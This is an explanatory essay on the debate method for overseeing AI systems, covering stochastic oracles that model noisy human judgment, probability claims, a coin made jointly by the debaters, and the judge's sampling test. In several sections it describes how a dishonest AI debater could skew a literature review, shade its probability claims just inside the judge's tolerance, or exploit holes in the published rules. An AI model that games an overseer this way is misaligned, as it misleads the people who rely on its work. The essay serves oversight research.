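# Debate with noisy human judgment: stochastic oracles and probability claims

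## Debate, oracles and the case where every answer is certain

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check in full. Two systems argue about a result, a human judge decides which is right, and the verdict is the reward that trains both. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras gave it a new mathematical form in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), and a conference version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024. In their form of debate, the judge looks at a single place in a long argument, and they prove, under stated assumptions, that the honest side wins.

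This matters because reading a whole piece of work can take an expert too long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of drafting a law or a contract. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so anyone grading a draft has to read every passage, and a draft that took an expert days to read would yield one training label. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe a similar problem in research. They imagine an AI agent that carries out a project in quantitative social science. The agent makes dozens of choices, and it might compute hundreds of statistics on subgroups and then write up the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the finished work hard to judge directly.

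A second system of equal ability, rewarded for finding fault, can do the reading. Irving and colleagues explain the idea with the board game Go. Hardly anyone can tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program of superhuman strength, is good. But if another copy of AlphaZero answers the move and the two play to the end, a novice can count the score. Their hope for debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they regard as a question for experiment.

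In ordinary work, the debaters play the "game" by narrowing their dispute. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe one system that submits a large software change and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value. The coder traces through the function, and the reviewer objects to the line of the trace where the code calls a library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. A person can then settle the matter by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

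Experiments have given mixed results on the separate question of whether real judges do better with debates than without them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people who read a debate on an unfamiliar technical topic went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, a real gain but still far from reliable, while people who heard from only one adviser did not improve. The theory leaves out persuasion. Its judge never weighs one speech against another and only answers one narrow question, or asks a person to answer it.

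### Human judgment as an oracle

The theory treats the task as a computation in which a program M takes an input x and, after T steps, outputs 1 (yes) or 0 (no). M can be computer code or a list of instructions in plain English, as long as a system can carry it out one step at a time. Some steps are mechanical, such as adding two numbers, and others need a person's opinion.

For those steps M may consult an *oracle*, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in a single step. Each such question is a *query*. The oracle represents human judgment, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use it to represent other outside information, such as search results or sensor readings. Treating judgment as a black box is a modest assumption in one respect, since nobody has a formula for what people will say, but it makes checking harder. Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s that a weak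 verifier can check the claims of a single, enormously powerful and untrusted prover. However, the main theorems showing this are false once the computation may call on an arbitrary oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make efficient checking possible again by having two provers compete.

The *transcript* of the computation is a string of T bits, one for each step, and its last bit is the output. Each bit depends on a few others that M reads to produce it. M reads a small fixed number of bits for a mechanical step, and up to l, the length of the question, for a step that consults the oracle.

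All three parties to a debate may query the oracle, but only the judge's queries take human time. When a debater "queries" the oracle, it uses what it learned in training to predict what a person would say. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an informal account of the same work, measures human effort only by the number of the judge's queries. Counting this way makes the later results seem to require very little human effort, but it assumes that the debaters can accurately predict human answers to any question that comes up. This is a strong assumption, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that it may attribute too much power to the debaters.

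### What an honest debater and a judge have to achieve

Call the first debater A, the second B and the judge V. A claims that M outputs 1 on input x, B disputes this, and V outputs 1 to accept the claim or 0 to reject it. A protocol, meaning the rules of the debate together with a prescribed way for each honest party to play, has to meet two conditions:

- **Completeness.** If the claim is true and A plays as prescribed, V accepts with probability at least c, whatever B does.
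- **Soundness.** If the claim is false and B plays as prescribed, V accepts with probability at most s, whatever A does.

Here c must be above one half and s below it. Any fixed gap between them is enough, because repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can make the chance of error as small as desired. When the computation involves no randomness, c can equal 1 and s can equal 0, so the honest side always wins.

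"Whatever B does" covers an opponent with unlimited computing power, but the honest side's computing power is limited. In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues showed that debate could in principle settle a huge class of problems, but they placed no limit on the computing power of either debater. The honest side's winning strategy might then take an exponential number of steps, which no actual AI system could carry out.

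*Doubly efficient* debate limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater must be able to win in polynomial time, ideally with little more work than solving the problem would take. The judge must use far less time, proportional to the length of one oracle question and at most proportional to the length of the input, and should ideally need only a fixed number of human answers however long the computation runs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues took the idea from research on delegated computation, where someone with a slow machine rents a fast one and wants to check its work without redoing it.

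### Cross-examination and the search for one wrong step

A and B can find an error in a long computation by repeatedly halving it. A states what the machine's memory looked like at the midpoint, B says whether the error lies before or after, and they repeat this on the chosen half. A computation of a million steps shrinks to one step in about twenty rounds. But V has to read a full description of the machine's memory in every round. The judge's work therefore grows with the amount of memory the task uses, and is large for a task that has to keep a whole literature in memory.

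Cross-examination removes this problem. The idea comes from *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues), a report on debates about physics puzzles that OpenAI researchers ran with human debaters. In one puzzle, an iceberg containing an air bubble floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases and the water spills over. The debater then changed what "the iceberg" meant depending on the objection: the ice and the air together if the opponent attacked the spilling, or the ice alone if the opponent attacked the displacement. Judges with a few hundred characters to read could not keep track of the switch.

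Barnes and colleagues addressed this by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent that has seen nothing after the moment it made its claim. The copy cannot predict which meaning of the claim will be convenient later. A dishonest debater therefore has to either commit to one meaning, which the honest debater can attack, or give conflicting answers, which the honest debater can show to the judge. This takes some setup with human debaters, but with a language model one only has to delete the later messages from its input and ask again.

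Brown-Cohen and colleagues build this into their definition. In a debate with cross-examination, any party may question independent copies of the debaters that cannot communicate with one another, and the judge may read chosen parts of the debate and skip the rest. The protocol then takes three steps:

1. A writes out the whole transcript of M on x, including a predicted human answer wherever M consults the oracle.
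2. B names one step that A got wrong, along with the places in the transcript on which that step depends.
3. V reads those few places and checks the step. If it is mechanical, V redoes it. If it calls for judgment, V puts the question to a person, once. V accepts A's claim if the step was right and rejects it if the step was wrong.

A true claim survives because A writes the correct transcript. Every step in it follows from the ones before, so B cannot name one that will fail the check.

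Suppose the claim is false, so M outputs 0 but A's transcript ends in 1. If every step followed correctly from the earlier ones, the transcript would end in 0, so at least one step does not follow. B can find such a step by running M and comparing the two transcripts from the beginning. B can always safely name the *first* bit where they differ, because everything before it is correct and the bit itself is not. A later bit can differ from the true transcript and still follow correctly from an earlier mistake. If B names such a bit, V will find that it follows, and B will lose a debate it should have won.

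A commits to everything at once, and almost all of the saving here comes from allowing the judge, V, to skip nearly all of it. The protocol does not use the copies, which become necessary when the debaters have to produce random numbers that neither can bias.

For any yes-or-no problem that a program can settle in T steps with oracle questions of length l, the honest debater always wins using O(T log T) time, while the judge uses O(l log T) time and at most one human answer. (The notation O(·) means "at most a constant multiple of".) The logarithms appear because naming a place in a list of T items takes about log T bits, which is about twenty bits for a million steps. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count exactly how many bits the judge reads in the related case of a logic circuit with no human questions. For a circuit with s gates, log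 s + 3 bits are enough, or about 23 bits for a million gates. The judge reads log s bits to identify the gate that B names, and one bit each for the value that A claims for that gate and the values of its two inputs.

A must write a transcript that contains the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. In the software example, this would mean documentation so complete that it already answered every plausible criticism. An AI system that reached its answer by some shortcut may be unable to produce such a transcript in reasonable time, and later work on recursive debate tries to remove this requirement.

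### A literature review on caffeine

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the running example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan to search the literature for studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized controlled trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, run the statistical analysis with a specified model, and then measure the sources of variation between the studies. This plan is the program M, and the existing literature is its input.

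Most of the plan is routine, such as looking up whether a trial ran for six weeks. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes judgment, so that step goes to the oracle once for every study. If the search turns up 300 studies, carrying out the plan by hand requires 300 expert opinions. A researcher who used AI predictions instead would have no reason to trust them without collecting those opinions anyway.

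In a debate, A carries out the plan and records each decision, with enough text from each study to support it. If A drops a trial as flawed and B disagrees, B names that entry. V then shows the trial to one expert, while nobody looks at the other 299, and asks whether it contains a clear methodological flaw. A wins the debate if the expert says yes, and B wins otherwise. The researcher doesn't have to supply the plan, because A can propose one with a justification for each part, and the program M then begins by checking the justification. After training, the debate still runs but no person takes part, and users accept A's output unless B objects.

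All this supposes that any competent person would give the same answer to "does this study contain a clear flaw?" Experts who rate medical trials for a living disagree. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compares two sets of risk-of-bias ratings for 108 physical therapy trials, one by authors working for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, and one by an outside panel. Agreement on the overall rating was 0.02, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The Cochrane authors rated 66 trials as high risk, and the panel rated 31 as high risk. Other comparisons found better agreement. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, which used a revised rating tool, the human reviewers' reliability ranged from 0.27 to 0.87 depending on which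 aspect of a trial they were rating, and even 0.87 leaves room for disagreement.

Now suppose that seven in ten experts would call a certain trial flawed, and that A has written "not flawed". If V asks one expert, the verdict on the whole review depends on which expert V happens to ask. Irving and colleagues noticed in 2018 that when the steps of a computation involve chance, a debater can choose a plausible outcome at each step and still arrive at a final result that would almost never occur. They left the design of a protocol for such cases open. In the caffeine review, a dishonest A could settle each disputed trial in favor of the conclusion it wants, always with an answer that some sensible expert would have given. The finished review might be one that hardly any panel of experts would produce, yet B could not point to any single entry as a plain mistake.

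## Human judgment modeled as a random answer with a fixed probability

If seven in ten experts would call a trial flawed, then neither "flawed" nor "not flawed" is the right entry for A to write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle such cases with a *stochastic oracle*, which answers each question with a random yes or no. Every question z has a fixed *acceptance probability*, p(z), the chance that the oracle answers yes, and every query is an independent draw with that probability. For the question of whether the disputed trial is flawed, p(z) is 0.7. Ten queries might bring six yeses or nine, and anyone who already knows p(z) learns nothing about the tenth answer from the first nine.

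The oracle is like a large pool of experts from which the judge picks a new person at random for every query. The acceptance probability p(z) is the share of the pool that would answer yes to the question z. The question includes everything the expert sees, so changing the wording makes it a different question, possibly with a different probability. But p(z) cannot depend on anything outside z, such as who recruited the experts, what month it is, or how the oracle answered earlier questions.

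### What counts as the correct answer

Because the oracle's answers are random, the program's output is random too, and two runs of the caffeine review could reach opposite conclusions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues follow the usual convention for randomized algorithms, in which the correct answer is yes if the program outputs yes with probability above 2/3 and no if that probability is below 1/3. They assume that no input falls in between, where a debate would have no correct answer to find.

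Suppose the review's conclusion depends on one disputed trial, and the program asks one expert about it. If p(z) = 0.7, the correct answer is yes, but if p(z) = 0.6, there is no correct answer. The programmer can fix this by having the program ask five experts and follow the majority, which raises the probability of yes to about 0.68, just above the threshold. So the correct answer depends on how the program uses human answers as well as on the answers themselves.

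Whether a claim is true also depends on whose answers define the oracle. The Cochrane authors and the outside panel would be two different oracles, and a claim about a review could be true relative to one and false relative to the other. The definition does not depend on whether caffeine actually helps students learn. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the aim as giving the AI the same training incentives it would have with unlimited human answers. A debate that achieves this saves human effort but still reproduces any mistakes the people would have made.

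Because answers to different questions are independent, the correct output can also be one that every expert would reject. Suppose half of the experts are strict and would flag all three of a review's trials, while the other half are lenient and would flag none. The program asks about each trial in turn and outputs yes if the trials differ in quality, meaning that at least one is flagged and at least one is not. No single expert would find a difference. But with a new expert for each trial, the three answers all agree with probability only 1/4, so the program outputs yes with probability 3/4. By the definition above, yes is therefore the correct output. The program's author can avoid this by putting the whole comparison to one person as a single question, but this makes the question longer for the judge.

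### Why people give different answers

A 70–30 split in human answers can have several causes, and the model represents them all by the same number. The model fits most naturally when people disagree but each has a settled view, and the judge asks someone new each time.

People also disagree with themselves. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person labeled news texts by topic twice, the second time without seeing the earlier labels. The two sets of labels agreed at about 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Consistency can be much higher on repetitive material. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), the sole annotator of medieval Latin documents made the same decision 99.3% to 100% of the time when a formula recurred weeks or months later, though exact repetition is an easy test.

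The model can account for a person's inconsistent answers if the inconsistency is random, but it may not be. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function in the story, then repeat the task months later. The expert chose much the same boundaries but changed the labels. The two sets of labels followed much the same sequence of functions, shifted by one step. A single shift changes many labels at once, and independent random changes would almost never produce this pattern. A judge who asks one person several questions therefore can't treat the answers as independent.

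Experts can also disagree because the question is ambiguous. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) points out that the same split can come from one shared, uncertain inference or from several firm readings of the text. All the experts might be unsure about the trial and lean 70 to 30 toward "flawed". Or 70% might take "clear flaw" to include a missing control for sleep, while 30% are certain that it doesn't. Both cases give p(z) = 0.7, but defining "clear flaw" in the program would remove the split only in the second.

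A better question can remove a good part of the disagreement among annotators, but probably not all of it. In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators of online comments went back over their disagreements and sorted them by cause. They had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on what they were judging. After they corrected slips and set aside answers that were compatible with each other, the figure was at least 72% for everything they judged. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations that the annotators themselves accepted as valid.

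This model does not correct errors that people share. If nine in ten experts hold the same mistaken belief about statistics, p(z) is 0.9 and the mistake becomes part of what the model defines as the correct answer. Larger samples only measure p(z) more exactly, so human answers that are wrong on average need separate treatment.

### How much correlation the judge's test can bear

The protocol needs independence most when the judge tests a disputed claim. The judge puts one question to many people and compares the share of yes answers with the probability that A stated. Suppose that each of n people says yes with probability p, and that any two of their answers have correlation c. The variance of the share of yes answers is then

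p(1 − p) · [c + (1 − c)/n].

Only the term containing n shrinks as the sample grows, so the standard deviation cannot fall below √(p(1 − p)c), however many people the judge asks.

When K = 1, where K measures how strongly the final result depends on the oracle's probabilities, the judge accepts a gap of less than 1/600. (The next section describes the protocol that sets this tolerance.) At p = 1/2 the floor on the standard deviation is √c/2, which is below 1/600 only if c is below 1/90,000, or about 0.00001. Even with a standard deviation equal to the tolerance, and errors that roughly follow a bell curve, an honest A who stated the probability exactly right would fail about one test in three. To reduce this to one in fifty, the error the proof allows the judge, c would have to be about 0.000002.

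Even a tiny correlation can exceed the limit. If the judge recruits through one of two agencies, chosen by a coin toss, and 49% of one agency's people would say yes compared with 51% of the other's, the correlation is 0.0004, which is 36 times the limit. A large sample would settle near 49% or 51%, depending on the agency, so A's honest claim of 50% would fail.

Differences between real panels can be much larger than that. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes five annotators who worked in teams of three, looking for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Agreement, again on a scale where 0 is chance, ranged from 0.75 on one team's batch to 0.28 on another's. The paper attributes this mostly to who was on the team and only slightly to the texts. These figures measure agreement rather than the share of yes answers, so they don't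 give a value for c, but they make it hard to believe that c would be as small as 0.00001 in a panel that nobody had designed for the purpose.

Careful sampling would help a lot. If the judge picks people at random from a large fixed list, their answers are independent even if they all went to the same medical school, because p(z) already includes the school's effect. Problems arise when something shifts the answers of the whole list, or of the part that responds, between the time the debaters learned to predict them and the time the judge asks. A widely read article on flaws in sleep studies could cause such a shift.

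### Whether the split among people is stable

The model also assumes that the acceptance probability is a real and lasting property of a question. The best evidence comes from *natural language inference*, a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked whether disagreement on this task is just noise around one true answer in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019). They showed each of 500 sentence pairs to 50 people, who moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. For each pair, they set ten ratings aside and fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture that could use several bell curves to the rest. If the disagreement were just noise, the extra curves should not help predict the ratings set aside.

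For most pairs one curve was enough, but for 20% of them the mixture contained a second group with more than a fifth of the weight. Where the two descriptions differed, the mixture usually predicted the unseen ratings better. In one of the divided pairs, the answer depended on whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. In a separate test, disagreement grew with more context. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 when people saw single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this exploratory, since longer texts also require more attention from raters.

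A larger study compared two separate groups of people directly. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. For two of their three sets, they chose items on which the five original annotators had split three to two. The majority of 100 people disagreed with the majority of five on 25% of these items in one set and 32% in the other, so a few answers are a poor guide to what a larger group would say. They then gave 200 items from each set to 100 new people.

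The two groups' distributions were close. On a measure of distance that runs from 0 to 1, they differed by 0.042 on the set with two possible answers and by 0.061 and 0.070 on the sets with three. By a rough calculation, two samples of 100 drawn from the same fixed probabilities would differ by about 0.04 with two answers and 0.06 with three, or slightly more if the measure uses logarithms to base 2. So the new group differed from the old one by about as much as chance alone would produce. This supports the stochastic oracle model quite well, since the proportions held steady even though individual answers are unpredictable.

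But the evidence is coarse. At an even split, a sample of 100 has a standard error of five percentage points, while the judge's tolerance is a sixth of one point. If Nie and colleagues had used all 464,500 labels on one question, they would have measured its acceptance probability to within about 1/1,400. Both groups also came from the same online workforce, and the experiment can't reveal any bias they share as a result. These workers typically spent 10 to 13 seconds on an item, which is quite different from an expert judging the methods of a clinical trial. There are no comparable data with hundreds of such experts per trial.

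### How well language models predict the split

An honest A has to state p(z) at every step where the program consults a person. When K = 1, the proof requires each stated probability to be within 1/1200 (less than a tenth of a percentage point) of the true one. This margin is half of the judge's tolerance, and the other half allows for sampling error by the judge.

In the proof, A reaches this precision by querying the oracle many times and averaging the answers. An actual AI system can query only its own predictions of human judgment. Averaging a million draws from them would estimate the predicted probability very precisely, but it wouldn't bring the predictions any closer to real people's judgments.

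Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured how large that difference can be. They gave 32 language models 1,000 items from each of Nie and colleagues' three sets, took one label per item from each model, and compared the proportions of each label with those from the 100 people. Together, the 32 models matched the human proportions only as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen human labels on the three sets, respectively. On the set with two possible answers, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the probability is about 0.16, nearly 190 times what the proof allows.

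Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help, because they tend to make the same errors. Extrapolating from their data, Li, Yu and Li estimate that the panel's worth would level off at between 2.4 and 4.0 human labels. A fixed correction wouldn't help much either, because the average offset accounts for at most 11% of the squared error and the rest varies from item to item. They found a worse match on 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, where a different panel of 32 models was worth about 1.5 human labels.

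Each model in this test had to give a label and could not state a probability, so the test does not show the best that a debater could do. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) models human answers in the same way as the stochastic oracle, with one probability per item, and notes that training usually pushes language models toward the majority label. This is especially so for models trained by reinforcement on answers that a program can check. A debater would have a different incentive, since it loses when its probability is inaccurate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect debaters to learn more about human judgment as they train, but it is uncertain how much they could learn from a small number of human answers, since they would need to be accurate on questions that nobody has asked before.

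Other recent work also finds that models capture human disagreement only partly. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as showing partial alignment that varies by model. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reports that every model tested came closer to the human distribution when judging text than when judging images. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, reports that larger models were more confident than smaller ones but further from the human annotations, and that the models matched some demographic groups consistently worse than others.

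The honest debater can be less precise when K is smaller, but must always be within 1/8, or 0.125, so an error of 0.16 is too large for any K. The 1/8 tolerance applies only when K is at most 1/150, which means human answers have almost no influence on the result.

Such errors hurt the honest side. If an honest A misjudges the pool at a single step, B can stop the debate there, the judge's sample will contradict A, and a true claim will lose. An honest B that predicts human judgment poorly may challenge a correct probability and lose a debate it should have won. Good average accuracy gives little protection, because a dishonest opponent can look for whichever of the T steps has the worst prediction.

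Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise this problem and leave it open. They ask whether the requirement could be relaxed by giving the debaters an oracle O′ that is only approximately correct, while the judge still consults the true oracle. They also note that current training methods often replace human raters with a *reward model*, a system trained to imitate human judgments from a limited number of examples. If the judge used such a model and the debaters could query it freely, they could predict its answers as precisely as they liked. The correct answer would then be defined relative to the reward model, so an honest debater would have to defend the model's answers even where people would disagree.

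## The protocol: probability claims, a shared coin and a sampling test

A dishonest debater can distort the caffeine review only because it writes down the human answers itself. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, A must instead state the probability of a yes at each step, and a random number that neither debater controls turns that probability into a yes or a no. B can object that A stated the wrong probability, and a large sample of human answers can settle that objection even when experts split on a trial and B can't object that "flawed" was the wrong answer.

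### One round of the debate

A claims that the program M outputs yes with probability at least 2/3, and B disputes this. The debate has T rounds, one for each bit of the transcript. How precise everyone has to be depends on d, which is 150K rounded up to a whole number, so d = 150 when K = 1. A round goes as follows:

1. A states a *probability claim*, p̂, for the chance that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits that M reads at this step. If the step consults the oracle, the honest claim is the acceptance probability of the question. If the step is mechanical, the honest claim is 0 or 1.
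2. Each side supplies a number between 0 and 1. An honest debater draws its number uniformly at random.
3. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so that 0.62 and 0.45 give 0.07. This is addition modulo 1.
4. A writes 1 as the next bit if the result is at most p̂, and 0 otherwise.
5. B either lets the debate continue or *aborts*, which ends it.

If B aborts, the judge V asks many people the question from that step and computes the share who answer yes. V rejects A's claim about M if this share differs from p̂ by 1/(4d) or more, and accepts it otherwise. The margin 1/(4d) is called the *tolerance* and equals 1/600 when K = 1. If B never aborts, V outputs the last bit of the transcript without asking anyone.

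In the protocol for deterministic answers, A could hand over its whole transcript at once. Here A writes one bit at a time, because each random result affects which questions come up later. For example, if the coin drops a trial from the review, the statistical analysis has to run on the trials that remain. Three hundred uncertain trials could be kept or dropped in 2^300 ways, and no debater could work through them all. Instead, the debate follows a single path, picked at random with the probabilities A stated.

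If those probabilities are right, the transcript is a fair sample of what M would do with real human answers, and its last bit is 1 with the same probability that M outputs yes. An honest A can therefore lose through bad luck. If M outputs yes with probability just over 2/3, A loses almost one debate in three even when it makes no mistakes and B never aborts. Repeating the debate reduces this risk.

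### Why A doesn't just state the majority answer

A simpler rule would not need the coin. If 70% of experts would call a trial flawed, A could write "flawed", and V could check that most experts agree. This would usually take far fewer experts than estimating the share precisely, since a few dozen answers are enough to tell a 70–30 split from an even one.

Majority answers can change the result of the program. Suppose a review reaches its conclusion only if eleven steps all pass, and 90% of experts would pass each step. With majority answers, every step passes, so the output is always yes. With a new expert at each step, the probability that all eleven pass is 0.9^11, or about 31%. This is below the one-third threshold, so the correct answer is no.

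The gap widens as the steps get weaker. If 51% of experts would pass each of ten steps, the majority rule again accepts the whole argument with certainty, while a panel with a new expert at each step would pass all ten only about once in 800 tries. A debater allowed to propose its own plan would have a reason to build it from such steps.

If someone still thinks a majority is the right standard for each step, the program should specify that standard, as with the earlier poll of five experts. With such a poll at each step, all ten steps pass about 92% of the time, so the correct answer becomes yes.

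M can't easily follow the majority of the entire pool. When opinion is almost evenly divided, a shift from 50.1% to 49.9% would reverse the answer. If A were honest but made an equally small error in predicting the split, A would write the wrong bit. Under the actual protocol, the same error changes A's probability claim by only 0.2 percentage points.

### Why the coin needs a number from each side

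If A drew the random numbers alone, its probability claims would barely constrain it. A could state every probability correctly and then announce whichever numbers produced the bits it wanted. Suppose experts are evenly split on 20 of the trials. A fair coin would settle all 20 in A's favor about once in a million debates, but an A that made up its own numbers could do this every time, and V's test would detect no error in its claims. If B drew the numbers alone, it could defeat a true claim in the same way.

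Because each side supplies a number, one honest debater is enough to make the coin fair. Suppose A has claimed p̂ = 0.75 and the dishonest side supplies 0.8. The next bit is 1 if the honest number falls between 0.2 and 0.95, an interval of length 0.75. If the dishonest side supplies 0.3 instead, the bit is 1 when the honest number is at most 0.45 or at least 0.7, and these two intervals also have a total length of 0.75. Adding a fixed number modulo 1 changes which honest numbers give a 1, but not the total length of the intervals they fill. So the bit is 1 with probability exactly p̂, whichever debater is honest.

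This argument fails if the dishonest side sees the honest side's number before picking its own. If A knows that B has drawn 0.62, A can reply with 0.38. The sum is then 0 modulo 1, so the next bit is 1 whatever A has claimed. If instead A had drawn 0.62 and B replied second, B could choose 0.37, which makes the sum 0.99 and the next bit 0 unless A's claim is at least 0.99. Tossing a coin over the telephone has the same problem, because whoever speaks second can decide the result.

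The protocol prevents this with cross-examination, in which separate copies of the debaters supply the numbers, so neither number can depend on the other. The honest debater also needs a real source of randomness. If its copy calculated a number from the debate so far by a fixed rule, an opponent could do the same calculation and know the number in advance.

The published protocol statement and its proof label the debaters' numbers differently. In the statement, which is worded the same in the 2023 preprint and the ICML version, A asks a copy of B for a number labeled z^A, and B asks a copy of A for z^B. In the proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have A produce z^A and B produce z^B, so the labels in the statement appear to have been swapped. The swap does not affect the protocol, because each side still contributes one number and the sum is the same in either order.

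A trusted random-number generator would work just as well as a coin made by the debaters. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) presents a version of the protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In that version, the coin is a fixed part of the rules, and neither debater influences it. Letting the debaters make the coin has the advantage that V doesn't have to supply or supervise it. If V had to draw a number in every round, its work would grow with T.

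### When B should abort, and why the coin gives it no excuse

At each step, an honest B estimates the probability by drawing many predicted human answers. It aborts only if A's claim differs from that estimate by at least 1/(2d). This threshold is twice V's tolerance, which may seem lenient for a debater whose job is to find mistakes.

B's threshold is higher than V's because B has to allow for V's sampling error as well as its own. Suppose again that K = 1, and that B sees a gap of at least 1/300. B's estimate is almost certainly off by less than 1/1200, so the true gap is more than 1/400. V's sample may shrink this by another 1/1200, which still leaves more than 1/600, so A fails. If B aborted over smaller gaps, the outcome of the debate could depend on a claim that V might well accept. At a true gap of exactly 1/600, V's sample would fall on either side of the limit about equally often.

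B decides whether to abort after seeing the coin, so a dishonest B facing an honest A could wait for a bit that helps A and then abort. An abort ends the debate rather than just canceling the round, so B can't keep discarding unfavorable bits until the debate goes its way. V's test then uses only A's claim and a new set of human answers, not the bit. An honest A passes this test with probability above 49/50 whether the coin came up 0 or 1.

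Aborting therefore gives B less than a 2% chance of winning. It helps B only when continuing the debate would give B an even lower chance, so the option to abort late can never reduce A's chance of winning by more than two percentage points at that moment. This issue doesn't arise in Irving's version, because B accepts or rejects the probability before the coin is drawn.

The rules as Brown-Cohen and colleagues state them have a larger hole. B should abort whenever A breaks the protocol, but V tests only the probability claim. Suppose A correctly claims 0.7, the two numbers add up to 0.9, and A writes 1 when it should have written 0. B aborts, V samples human answers and finds that 70% are yes, and A wins. The proof doesn't consider this kind of cheating because it assumes that A sets each bit as the coin requires. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* likewise describes B's objection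 only as a complaint about a wrong probability.

The hole is easy to close. In the Lean version, the protocol draws the bit, so A cannot write a different one. If the debaters make their own coin, V could check A's claim without human judgment by adding the two numbers and comparing the result with the claim before it samples anyone.

### A claim of three quarters, tested

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the test with the caffeine review. A is deciding whether to leave out a study and claims that a human would find a clear methodological flaw in it with probability 3/4. Suppose the two random numbers are 0.62 and 0.45. Their sum modulo 1 is 0.07, which is below 0.75, so the next bit is 1, meaning "flawed". A drops the study, and B aborts.

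V now asks human raters whether the study contains the flaw. With K = 1, A wins if between about 74.83% and 75.17% of them say yes. If 74.9% say yes, V accepts A's claim about the whole review, even though the debate stopped at this study and A never wrote the later steps. This makes sense as a rule of the game, though it would be a strange way to judge a review by itself. B could have objected to any earlier claim or waited for a later one, but chose to challenge a claim that turned out to be accurate.

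If only 70% of the raters find a flaw, A loses because it gave the wrong probability. This is true even though most raters agree with A that the study is flawed, and dropping the study was also the more likely result under the true probability. A would also lose if 80% found a flaw, since understating the probability distorts the coin just as much as overstating it.

If the two numbers had added up to 0.8, the coin would have gone the other way, and an honest A would have had to keep a study that three quarters of raters would throw out. This would look like an error to a reader of the finished review, but B would gain nothing by objecting, because V would ask the same question of the same pool and again find a share close to 75%.

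In their example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say only that the share of raters has to be "sufficiently close" to 3/4. For K = 1, the protocol prescribes a sample of about 20 million answers, far more than a researcher could collect from a few dozen colleagues.

### Shading claims within the tolerance

The test still lets a dishonest A shift every claim slightly in the direction it prefers, by a little less than V's tolerance. For example, when K = 1 and the true probability is 0.75, A can claim 0.7515. An honest B doesn't abort, because it does so only when the gap appears to reach 1/300, or about 0.0033. A can even go somewhat beyond V's tolerance, because B will almost certainly not abort as long as the true gap stays below 1/400, and V runs no test unless B aborts.

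A risks rejection if it misstates a probability by much more than this. At a true gap of 1/300, B's estimate is about equally likely to fall on either side of B's limit, so B aborts about half the time, and V then almost always rejects the claim. If A misstated ten claims by this much, it would get all ten through in about one debate in a thousand.

How much A can gain while staying within the limits depends on the program. In the review with eleven steps, each with 90% support, K is about 6.9, because raising every probability from 0.9 to 1 would raise the chance of a yes from 31% to 100%. The tolerance is therefore tighter, at about 1/4,100. If A shades all eleven claims upward by this amount, the chance of a yes rises from 31.4% to 31.5%. The tolerance always shrinks in proportion as K grows, so shading the human answers has only a small effect on the final result. However, a program with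 a large K needs a tolerance too small for any real sample to test.

This protection doesn't extend to the mechanical steps. As written, the rules allow the same tolerance there, even though the true probability is exactly 0 or 1. With K = 1, A could claim 0.9985 at a step where the correct bit is certainly 1. Neither B's rule nor V's test would catch it, and the coin would produce a wrong bit about 1.5 times in a thousand. A long computation might give A thousands of places to try this, such as wherever the program updates a running result A wants to flip. K doesn't limit the damage, because it measures only how the output responds to changes in human answers.

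The remedy is to require A to claim exactly 0 or 1 at every mechanical step and to let B abort if A claims anything else. An honest A would do this anyway, and V can check the claim by redoing the step.

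## How small errors in probability add up over many steps

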